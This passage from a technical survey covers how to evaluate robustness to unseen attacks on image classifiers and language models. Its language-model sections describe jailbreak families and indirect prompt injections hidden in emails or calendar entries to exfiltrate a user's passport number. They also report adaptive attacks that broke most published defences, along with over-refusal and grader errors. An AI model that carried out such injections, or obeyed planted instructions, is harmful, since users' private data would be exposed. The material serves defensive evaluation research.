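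Training against changes of length 0.1 protects against corruptions that are mostly ten or more times as large. The flat-boundary example suggests why. If training moves the boundary from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2, the error under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ falls from 16% to 2.3%, but an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can still cross the boundary every time.

The dataset matters as well as the perturbation size used in training. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, standard training gave 47.5% accuracy under corruptions, while adversarial training at the best sizes gave 47.7% for L∞ and 48.4% for L2. Small sizes therefore avoid the harm that Rusak and colleagues saw on ImageNet but bring little benefit. Kireev and colleagues chose the sizes using the test corruptions, which could have inflated these results, but the test accuracies stayed the same when they repeated the selection on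 four other corruptions.

Differences in dataset and in the perturbation size used for training explain most of the disagreement. Small perturbations help a lot on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on the ImageNet subset. The larger perturbations usually used have little net effect on CIFAR-10, where the network and training settings can determine whether they help or hurt, and they clearly hurt on ImageNet.

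The best perturbation size for training is much larger for held-out attacks than for corruptions. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues' network trained at an L2 size of 1 averaged 45.8% on the core attacks, compared with 7.4% for a standard network. At the same size, Kireev and colleagues' smaller network was slightly worse on corruptions than one with no adversarial training. On ImageNet, raising the L2 size from 1 to 5 raised UA2 from 6.4% to 13.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 69.1% to 56.1%. A developer who tuned the perturbation size on corruptions would therefore choose one well below the size that works best against held-out attacks.

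### Combining PixMix with adversarial training

Developers can combine augmentation with adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues combined PixMix augmentation with L∞ adversarial training, and this did better than either method alone on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures, % | UA2, % |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
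| L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

PixMix also recovered some of the accuracy on unaltered pictures that networks lost through adversarial training. The standard network had a UA2 of 7.4%. PixMix alone raised it by 7.6 points, and L∞ training at 4/255 alone raised it by 29.9. Using both raised it by 37.7 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate gains. This suggests that the two methods fix different weaknesses, although the network trained with PixMix alone was smaller than the others.

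Combining adversarial training with data augmentation can also improve accuracy on common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues added a fast approximation of LPIPS-bounded adversarial training to AugMix, which raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on the corrupted ImageNet subset.

### Corruption accuracy as evidence about attacks

Some papers still treat corruption accuracy as evidence of resistance to unseen attacks. *Generalist++*, from 2025, trains separate networks for unaltered images and for different kinds of noise, and repeatedly merges their parameters. It tests the merged networks on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity and on three similar datasets. One merged network has 77.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 75.2% for ordinary adversarial training. The paper concludes that its method has better "resistance to OOD attacks", where OOD (out of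 distribution) means unlike the training data. But these corruptions are not attacks, because nobody optimized them against the networks.

The paper's results allow a rough test of the inference. For 15 ResNet-18 networks, the paper reports accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, on unaltered images and under AutoAttack. The table gives the rank correlation of CIFAR-10-C accuracy with each of the other two, with AutoAttack accuracy averaged over the L∞ and L2 results.

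| Networks included | Correlation with accuracy on unaltered pictures | Correlation with accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Without the paper's own three | 0.82 | −0.07 |
| Without the three lowest on CIFAR-10-C | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Corruption accuracy follows accuracy on unaltered pictures fairly closely in every row, but how closely it follows accuracy under attack depends on which networks are included. The last row matters because at least one of the three lowest results looks suspicious. A ResNet-18 trained with a method called MSD has 82.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures but only 48.0% on CIFAR-10-P, a related dataset of corruption sequences, where a wider network trained the same way has 85.8%. If all three low results are errors, the link to attack accuracy is moderately strong, though much of it comes from the paper's own networks. The attacks were also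 not held out for every network, since many trained on L∞ noise and some on L2 noise too.

Perceptual adversarial training is a counterexample in which the attacks were left out of training. The two networks that Laidlaw and colleagues trained this way on the ImageNet subset had by far the highest union accuracies over five other attacks. But when Kireev and colleagues tested a perceptually trained network from the same team on corruptions, its accuracy averaged 45.2%, below the 47.5% of a smaller network with standard training. The perceptually trained network was 9.2 points behind at the mildest severity, where its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures matters most, and 3.7 points ahead at the highest.

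## Held-out attack tests for language models

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer to a request that the developer wants the model to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Researchers can test defences against both with held-out attacks, but they have to redefine an attack's family, strength and success because text has no pixel values and a reply has no fixed label.

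### What replaces distortions and labels

A family of text attacks is a way of wording prompts or searching for them. The test suite in *TERM* (2026), a paper on a new jailbreak defence, has seven families, including role-play personas, encoded instructions, other languages and automatically optimized suffixes.

Language-model attack families are less distinct than warping and snow, because one prompt can combine a persona with an encoding. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on twelve families, but three of these are the same persuasion attack written by different generators, and two others use an attacking model to refine the prompt. Holding out one of these five while training on similar ones would be an easy test.

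Every jailbreak contains a request, and a detector may learn to recognise the request instead of the attack. In one of the twelve families, the released prompts all shared the same underlying request. *Beyond AUROC* therefore adds a version with 850 different requests and also tests those requests without the attack, so that an evaluator can isolate the attack's effect.

An image attack has to preserve the image's true label. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak is that the altered prompt still asks for the same harmful thing and the reply provides it. If a model refuses to explain how to break into a house but agrees to write a story in which a burglar "got in somehow", the attacker still hasn't learned how to break in. A grader, which in most studies is another language model, has to judge whether each reply provides what the original prompt asked for. Prompt injections can be easier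 to score, because a program can check whether the model took the action the attacker wanted.

### Queries and computation as attack strength

An attacker may rewrite every word of a prompt, so no ε limits the change. Evaluators usually limit the number of queries to the model instead. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object that one query can take far more computation than another, so they measure an attack's strength by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens (pieces of words) takes about $2NL$ operations, so running an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 tokens takes about 3.2 trillion.

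Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within $\lambda$ queries, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average computation spent by then. The cost of reaching a success rate $\tau$ is

$$C_{@\tau} = \min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge \tau\big\}$$

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three families of attack, with up to ten queries each, on the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set from 2024. Each cell below gives the success rate after ten queries, then the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate, in trillions of operations.

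| Model | Gradient-based | Refinement by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99%, 20.0 | 99%, 15.5 | 99%, 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73%, 399.7 | 97%, 38.9 | 94%, 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36%, not reached | 98%, 31.3 | 86%, 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 67%, 189.0 | 75%, 44.8 | 83%, 24.5 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient-based attack needed about 18 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%. Comparing attacks at equal query budgets hides this difference. Comparing them by computation can also mislead when models differ in size. The gradient-based attack used 20 times as much computation on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one, but the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from running a larger model.

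Extra safety training made the Qwen3 model more resistant to refinement but less resistant to the gradient-based attack. The average attack success rate over the three families is 75% with the training and 73% without it, while the highest rate is 83% with the training and 98% without it. As with image classifiers, which model ranks higher depends on the summary score used.

Attack success rates measured with a small budget of tries poorly predict the rates at larger budgets. Suppose each try succeeds with a probability of 10% on half the requests and 0.01% on the other half. Ten tries succeed on about 33% of requests and 1,000 tries on about 55%, and nearly all further successes come from the harder half. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied an attack that keeps trying variations, with budgets of around 10,000 tries. The attack's success rate did not follow a fixed power law, and the shape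 of the curve at large budgets depended on the hardest prompts in the dataset.

Researchers disagree about whether to limit the attacker's budget at all. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defence can deter attackers by increasing the resources they need to succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give their attackers ample computation, because they don't consider a defence secure if an attacker can break it with a day on a GPU cluster. The appropriate budget depends largely on whether the attacker can reuse the result. An attacker has reason to use far more computation on a prompt injection that works on thousands of users than on a jailbreak that answers one question.

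### Training on some families and testing on others

Two defences from 2024 were meant to work without relying on a list of attack families. Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations, rather than its prompts, during training. Circuit breakers retrain the model so that its internal representations are diverted when it starts to produce harmful text. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* later trained an attacking model to look for new strategies. The attacking model succeeded in 73% of attempts against a circuit-breaker model and, using transferred attacks, in 57% against a model with latent adversarial training.

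Newer defences can still do very well on attack families left out of training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The paper compares training on all three kinds of harmful prompt with training on only one.

| Harmful prompts used in training | Attacks rejected, % | Benign prompts passed, % | Over-refusal, % |
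|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |
| Plain harmful requests | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| Gradient-optimized jailbreaks | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |

Training on plain requests, without any jailbreaks, worked almost as well as training on everything. The defence probably recognises the harmful request inside each prompt, which is present whichever attack family the evaluator holds out. The result is useful if attackers leave the request recognisable, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who keep disguising the request until this particular defence misses it.

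Transfer can also be harmful. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-27B to behave the same way with and without a misleading context. They trained each version on one problem and tested it on the others. Jailbreaks succeeded 49% of the time against the model without this training, but 87% of the time against the version trained to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. They suggest that this version had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

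Training on jailbreaks left the jailbreak rate at 51%, so it didn't help even against the kind of attack used in training. It did reduce the extra compliance caused by prefill attacks from 52 to 34 points. These attacks tamper with the start of the model's reply. Extra compliance is measured by subtracting how often the model complies without the attack, so it can also fall because the model complies more often without the attack.

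*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that adversarial training transferred unevenly between types of attack in models that rate or rank texts. Stronger training against small word changes often had little effect on robustness to inserted text, or even reduced it.

### Safety classifiers and the source of their prompts

Many developers put a separate classifier in front of the language model to catch attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested simple linear classifiers of this kind, which take a language model's internal activations as input, on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random benign one. AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset appears in both training and testing, and 0.912 when each dataset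 was held out of training in turn.

The classifier performed much worse on some test sets than on average. At the standard threshold, it caught 98.9% of the prompts in one held-out set of injections but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. A version built on a smaller language model caught none of the prompts in that injection set.

Part of the reason may be that datasets are easy to tell apart. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. If a dataset contains only attacks, a classifier can label its prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset's style. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. Fomin also points out that a held-out dataset tests a change of data, so a classifier could pass this test and still fail against someone trying to evade it.

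AdvGuard detected held-out prompt-leakage attacks almost perfectly, but it may have done so partly by learning what the benign prompts look like. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* held out the attack families but split one pool of benign prompts between training and testing. A stricter test would also hold out a source of benign prompts.

A language model's own safety training data can also overlap with the test prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured vulnerability to each of 3,212 prompts. The set of prompts that worked changed more when the safety data was replaced than when training was repeated with the same data. Almost all of the extra change was on prompts from one dataset, WildJailbreak, possibly because the safety data that was replaced had included WildJailbreak's training examples.

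*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on public prompts and newly written ones. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, had an accuracy of 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The two sets are not directly comparable, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that flagged nothing would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

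That imbalance can't explain the whole drop. With 91.0% accuracy on the public set, Qwen3Guard made about 117 errors, so it flagged at least 85% of the 800 harmful prompts. On the new set it was right 49 times, so it flagged at most 36% of the 135 harmful prompts. Young suspects that the guards trained on the public prompts. Another possible cause is that over half of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may be harder to recognise.

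A similar result in *GuardNet* (2026) is weaker evidence of memorization. A published detector had a perfect F1 score on data that overlapped with public sets and a score of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. But those prompts are plain harmful and harmless requests, and the detector is meant to recognise injections. Fomin found that what appears to be the same detector flagged none of the plain harmful requests, so the score of zero may only show that the test didn't match the detector's task.

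### Adaptive attacks on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini models as assistants with access to a user's email or calendar. The attacker hid instructions in an email or calendar entry to make the model send out private data, such as a passport number. The attacker didn't know the user's data or conversation, so the same text had to work across many invented conversations that had not been used in the search for it. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right function with the private data. One such text against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce.

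Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three automated attacks. They first optimized the attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.0 and ran them unchanged on the defended versions. Then they optimized the attacks again with each defence in place. These adaptive attacks did at least as well as the fixed ones in 16 of the 24 pairs of defence and attack.

In the other eight pairs, the fixed attack did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gives the search a noisy or uneven signal, a problem similar to gradient masking in image classifiers, so the search gets stuck even though successful attacks exist. Attacks found on the undefended model avoid this problem. A real attacker could try both and keep the better one, so an evaluator should report the higher success rate for each pair. All 24 comparisons used a single scenario, stealing a passport number through the calendar.

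Gemini 2.5's developers added successful attacks to its training data. They held out tools rather than attack families, so training included attacks through email but none through the calendar. The table gives the success rates of adaptive attacks in per cent.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
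| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

On a fixed test of 1,799 prompts, with attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0 and five tools absent from the training, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

The table shows less clearly whether protection carries over to a new tool. The tree search results suggest that it hardly does, but the beam search attack failed completely on the held-out calendar. Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model, and Shi and colleagues think this made it easier to attack with natural language. Without a version of Gemini 2.5 that didn't get the extra training, nobody can separate the effect of that training from the effect of greater capability.

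### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran a broader adaptive evaluation of twelve published defences. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human participants, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

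Three of the twelve defenses trained models on known attacks in the hope that they would resist new ones. Attacks on two of these, circuit breakers and StruQ, succeeded in every test. Against the third, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% with a fixed attack to 96% with the search. Nasr and colleagues compare this kind of training to training image classifiers on a fixed set of weak adversarial examples, which also fails against a stronger search.

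The next table covers defences that protect Gemini 2.5 Pro against prompt injection. The search could use up to 800 queries. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the system completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, % | Search, % | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74.2 |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28 | 99 | 75.3 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 73.2 |
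| PromptGuard (detector) | 26 | 94 | 72.2 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28 | 90 | 58.8 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15 | 90 | 39.2 |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0 | 89 | 57.7 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0 | 71 | 39.2 |

A success rate of zero for the fixed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The fixed attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded 75% of the time.

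Human attackers as a group outperformed the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search.

Both studies tested models from 2025, so their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for models from late 2026. Researchers still use fixed tests. *TERM*, from November 2026, runs the same attack prompts against every defence on a given model. This compares the defences more evenly, but it doesn't test any defence against an attack adapted to that defence.

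### Grader error

A grader's mistakes can make a defence look effective when it isn't. Let $p$ be the true success rate of an attack, $t$ the share of successes that the grader recognises and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

$$m = p\,t + (1-p)\,u$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of attempts ($p$), and the grader marks 90% of the successes ($t$) and 5% of the failures ($u$) as successful. The measured success rate is then 39%. If a defence makes the replies longer and more confused but no less harmful, and the grader now recognises only half of the successes, the measured rate falls to 23%, although the attacker succeeds as often as before.

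Graders do make errors this large. In a small comparison with human labels, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that one widely available grader was right on 71% of replies from undefended models and 75% of replies from defended ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 and 0.49 respectively. The paper also notes that a grader's reliability depends on how the model under attack tends to reply, so an evaluator should check the grader separately with and without the defence.

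Papers also use different graders, so two papers may report different success rates even if the models behaved identically. *JailMeter* (2026) compares eight grading methods, five from papers on attacks and three from benchmarks.

Grading only one reply per prompt can hide successful attacks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) graded ten replies to each prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A test that sampled only a harmless reply to such a prompt would record the attack as a failure.

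A grader can also count failed attacks as successes when an attack uses the grader's score to guide its search. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving the real goal, so they manually checked the attacks graded as successful.

### Over-refusal

A language model that refuses every request gets a perfect score against jailbreaks, so attack results mean little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

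In the table of Gemini 2.5 Pro defences, the search succeeded least often against PIGuard, but the system completed only about half as many tasks with PIGuard as without it. *AttentionSwitch* has a milder drawback. Its over-refusal rate is about 10%, presumably measured on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because it passes about 98% of ordinary prompts. One of the most effective defences for Gemini 2.0 was a warning not to reveal private data, which could also stop a user from sending that data to someone they trust.

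Detectors can fail by flagging harmless prompts or by missing harmful ones. One detector that Fomin tested caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. In Young's tests, the LlamaGuard models let through 97 to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of harmful ones.

A fair comparison of detectors uses the same false alarm rate for each. Fomin did this for his classifier and a language model asked to judge the same prompts. The language model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections depending on how he worded the question, but with the wording that led it to catch 93%, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. At a false alarm rate of 3.5%, the classifier caught 68.2% of the injections and the language model caught 46.0%.

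## Whether held-out scores predict robustness to new attacks

A developer who reads that a model averages 26% accuracy over eight held-out attacks usually wants to know how it will do against an attack nobody has written yet. Predicting this from the average requires an assumption about where new attacks come from. Kaufmann and colleagues treat the attackers a deployed model will meet as random draws from a fixed distribution, and use their eight core attacks to represent that distribution. If the core attacks and all future attacks were independent draws from one distribution, the average over the eight would be an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy against the next one.

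Even then, the estimate would be very rough for any single new attack. The L∞-trained ViT-base in ImageNet-UA averages 25.8%, and its eight accuracies have a standard deviation of 16.3 points. If accuracies were normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for one more attack would be

$$25.8 \pm 2.36 \times 16.3 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{8}} \approx 25.8 \pm 41$$

The new accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 67%.

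### Why the attacker's choice matters

Real attackers favor methods that work, so a model's average accuracy across attacks can overstate its robustness to them. Suppose an attacker writes five new attacks, and the ViT-base's accuracy under each is a random draw from its eight published accuracies. If the attacker tries all five and keeps the most effective one, the model's expected accuracy is about 11%, less than half the published average.

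An attacker who knows the defence can do even better by looking for changes that the model handles badly. The distribution of attacks then depends on the model, so no fixed suite can represent it for every model. Attackers who tuned their methods to language-model defences broke most of those defences.

Kang and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their suite does not guarantee robustness to all conceivable attacks. They defended it by comparing it to tests of distribution shift, which evaluate a model on images unlike its training data. The comparison is only partly apt, because changes in weather or camera, unlike attacks, are not chosen to fool the classifier.

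### Predicting from the training attack

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models to measure how well robustness to one attack predicts robustness to others. They include 396 models trained on CIFAR-10 with L∞ noise, 239 trained on CIFAR-10 with L2 noise, and 56 trained on ImageNet with L∞ noise.

The benchmark changes either the images or the attack. The first kind of test uses the same attack as in training, but on images from 23 shifted datasets. These are the 15 common corruptions and eight other collections, such as newly gathered photographs and artistic renditions. The second kind uses ordinary test images and one of six attacks that the models did not train on.

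For each test, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the new accuracy from accuracy under the training attack on ordinary pictures. They report R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains. For most of the 23 data shifts, R² is above 0.9. The exceptions include noise, fog, reduced contrast and some of the artistic pictures. The results for new attacks are much more uneven:

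| New attack | Link with accuracy under the training attack |
|---|---|
| Same norm, larger size | strong, R² above 0.7 in every group |
| Different Lp norm | strong, R² above 0.7 in every group |
| ReColorAdv (recolouring) | fairly strong |
| Perceptual PGD (LPIPS bound) | weak |
| StAdv (warping) | weak, R² near 0 for L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models |
| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPIPS bound) | weak, R² near 0 for L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models |

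A developer can predict fairly well how a model will handle a familiar attack on new images, or a new version of pixel noise. But among L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under the training attack is almost useless for predicting accuracy under warping.

### A forecast for existing methods

Li and colleagues also extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical model with 100% accuracy under its training attack. Its predicted average accuracy over the six new attacks is 52% for L∞ training on CIFAR-10, 35% for L2 training on CIFAR-10 and 52% for ImageNet. For shifted pictures, the predictions are 66%, 71% and 43%, respectively.

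The published results for L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models imply a line of roughly

$$\text{average over six new attacks} \approx 4.8 + 0.47 \times \text{accuracy under the training attack}$$

A ten-point gain in accuracy under the training attack is associated with a gain of fewer than five points under the new attacks. Using a larger network improves accuracy under the new attacks even less. Replacing a WideResNet-28-10 with a network that has more than eleven times as many parameters raised accuracy from 60.9% to 64.8% under the training attack, but only from 33.6% to 33.9% under the new attacks.

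The 52% figure is an extrapolation, not a hard limit. The best model listed has 70.7% accuracy under the training attack, so the line extends almost 30 points beyond the data. The line also describes only the kinds of training that produced the data, and some methods already do much better than it predicts. The forecasts below are calculated from the published results.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under the L∞ training attack, % | Forecast for the six new attacks, % | Measured, % |
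|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.4 | 29.3 | 26.5 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8 | 30.0 | 46.2 |
| MMA | 41.9 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5 | 37.3 | 46.7 |
| Variation regularization | 49.9 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) introduced variation regularization, which penalises a network if its features change a lot when an attacker alters the image. The three later built MultiRobustBench with others.

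The network trained with hypersphere embedding scores within six points of the forecast for a perfect model, although the training attack still fools it on nearly half the images. Some of these gains could reflect attacks that failed to find adversarial images that exist. Li and colleagues checked their noise attack against AutoAttack and got closely matching results, but they describe no similar check for the warping, recolouring or LPIPS attacks.

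### Many models, few kinds of defence

A correlation across hundreds of models is strong evidence about a new kind of defence only if the sample contains many kinds. Li and colleagues trained 519 of the 706 models themselves, using 20 architectures but only four closely related training methods, so the fitted line mostly describes how those methods behave.

Among the 20 L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main comparison, accuracy under the training attack has a correlation of 0.50 with average accuracy under the six new attacks. The correlation is 0.89 without the two models that used hypersphere embedding and adaptive smoothing. Removing the worst outliers always raises a correlation, but these two are also the models with unusual training. Accuracy under the training attack predicts accuracy under the new attacks well for models trained with familiar methods, but it would have been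 misleading for these two.

The correlations also depend on which ordinary models the sample includes. When Li and colleagues removed the weakest models, the correlations with recolouring and with a different norm weakened for L∞ training on CIFAR-10. For L2 training, most of the correlations with new attacks strengthened, because the researchers' own models and the published ones followed different trend lines.

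On ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues found that among adversarially trained models, robustness to Lp noise correlates with average accuracy on the benchmark's core attacks. But ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no adversarial training, averages 19.2% on the core attacks and has 0.0% accuracy under L∞ noise. An L∞-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.0% on the core attacks, though its accuracy under L∞ noise is 38.9%.

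### From the 2019 attacks to the 2023 attacks

These results concern prediction from a single attack. A suite of several attacks might predict better. The two versions of ImageNet-UA allow a small test, because four of the eight core attacks in the 2023 version already existed in 2019 (JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor) and four were new (Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel). The averages below are calculated from Kaufmann and colleagues' results for ten models.

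| Model | Four older attacks, % (rank) | Four new attacks, % (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 31.4 (1) | 20.3 (3) |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 26.5 (2) | 18.3 (5) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 25.3 (3) | 30.2 (1) |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 17.4 (4) | 10.4 (8) |
| Swin-base | 16.9 (5) | 13.4 (6) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 16.6 (6) | 21.9 (2) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 16.4 (7) | 19.0 (4) |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 8.9 (8) | 11.1 (7) |
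| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 6.0 (9) | 6.2 (9) |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4 (10) | 1.8 (10) |

The rank correlation between the models' scores on the older and new attacks is 0.64. Scores on the older attacks correctly predict which of two models does better on the new ones for 34 of the 45 pairs. But 17 of those correct predictions involve at least one of the two weakest models. Among the other eight models, the predictions are correct for 17 of 28 pairs, only slightly better than the 14 expected by chance.

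This is an easy test of whether held-out scores predict robustness to new attacks, because several of the researchers had also worked on the 2019 suite. Attacks from an unconnected team might differ more from those in the suite.

### The recommendation of L2 training

The 2019 study also led to a specific recommendation. Its best L2-trained network had a mean score of 50.7, compared with 42.3 for the best L∞-trained one, so Kang and colleagues proposed L2 training as the baseline for robustness to unforeseen attacks. Four years later, an L2-trained ResNet-50 still led an L∞-trained one by 13.9% to 10.0%, a lead that disappears without JPEG, the attack closest to L2 noise. The table separates the older attacks from the new ones:

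| Attack | L2-trained, % | L∞-trained, % | L2 lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG (older) | 39.7 | 6.9 | +32.8 |
| Elastic (older) | 11.9 | 11.8 | +0.1 |
| Snow (older) | 15.4 | 15.6 | −0.2 |
| Gabor (older) | 2.5 | 1.2 | +1.3 |
| Wood (new) | 19.4 | 23.9 | −4.5 |
| Glitch (new) | 12.2 | 14.4 | −2.2 |
| Kaleidoscope (new) | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Pixel (new) | 9.7 | 5.2 | +4.5 |
| Mean of older attacks | 17.4 | 8.9 | +8.5 |
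| Mean of new attacks | 10.4 | 11.1 | −0.7 |

The L2-trained network has no advantage on the new attacks. Kang and colleagues' 2019 average included JPEG and L1 noise, so a third of the attacks in it were closely related to L2 training. A developer who followed their advice would have gained little against the later attacks.

The 0.7-point difference is too small to show that L∞ training is better, especially with only two networks and four new attacks. L2 training's advantage on Pixel alone is as large as L∞ training's advantage on Wood. The training sizes probably don't explain the change from 2019. On the scale of 255, the 2023 networks were trained at an L2 size of about 1,275 and an L∞ size of 8. The closest pair from 2019, trained at 1,200 and 8, scored 46.8 and 42.2 respectively.

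Kang and colleagues found in 2019 that L2 and L∞ training both improve average robustness to attacks outside training. This held on the four new attacks, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50s average 10.4% and 11.1%, compared with 1.8% for the standard one. The 2019 results predicted this large difference between defended and undefended networks, but not the smaller one between two defences.

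### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack as a surprise

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) of Laidlaw and colleagues can stand in for an unexpected new attack. Most of the networks in their study were trained on older attacks, so the results show what a developer could have predicted before LPA existed.

Accuracy under other attacks would have badly overestimated accuracy under LPA. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, even the most robust network has only 2.4% accuracy under LPA, though it averages 46.4% over five other attacks.

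The ranking was more predictable. Among the ten CIFAR-10 networks that were not trained on LPIPS-bounded images, average accuracy over L∞ noise, L2 noise, StAdv and ReColorAdv has a rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under LPA. But half of the ten have 0.0% accuracy under LPA, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between networks that fail completely and networks that nearly do. Two of the best networks have almost the same average but differ under LPA. The one trained with manifold regularization averages 42.9% and has 9.1% accuracy under LPA, while the one trained on all four attacks averages 41.2% and has 1.1%.

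Laidlaw and colleagues propose LPA accuracy as a proxy for robustness to a range of attacks, because the networks with the highest LPA accuracy also had the highest union accuracy. But those networks had trained on a version of LPA. Dai and colleagues provide a better test because they added a new method, variation regularization, to the same LPIPS training. Their union accuracy covers the same four attacks, and λ is the weight of the regularization penalty.

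| LPIPS bound in training | λ | Union accuracy, % | Accuracy under LPA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 28.2 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

With the smaller training bound, the strongest penalty greatly improved both LPA accuracy and union accuracy. With the larger bound, it tripled LPA accuracy but raised union accuracy by only one point. The network in the third row has three times the LPA accuracy of the one in the fourth but lower union accuracy. A developer can therefore use LPA accuracy to detect a very weak network, but raising that accuracy may add little robustness to other attacks.

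### A bound on the loss under an unforeseen attack

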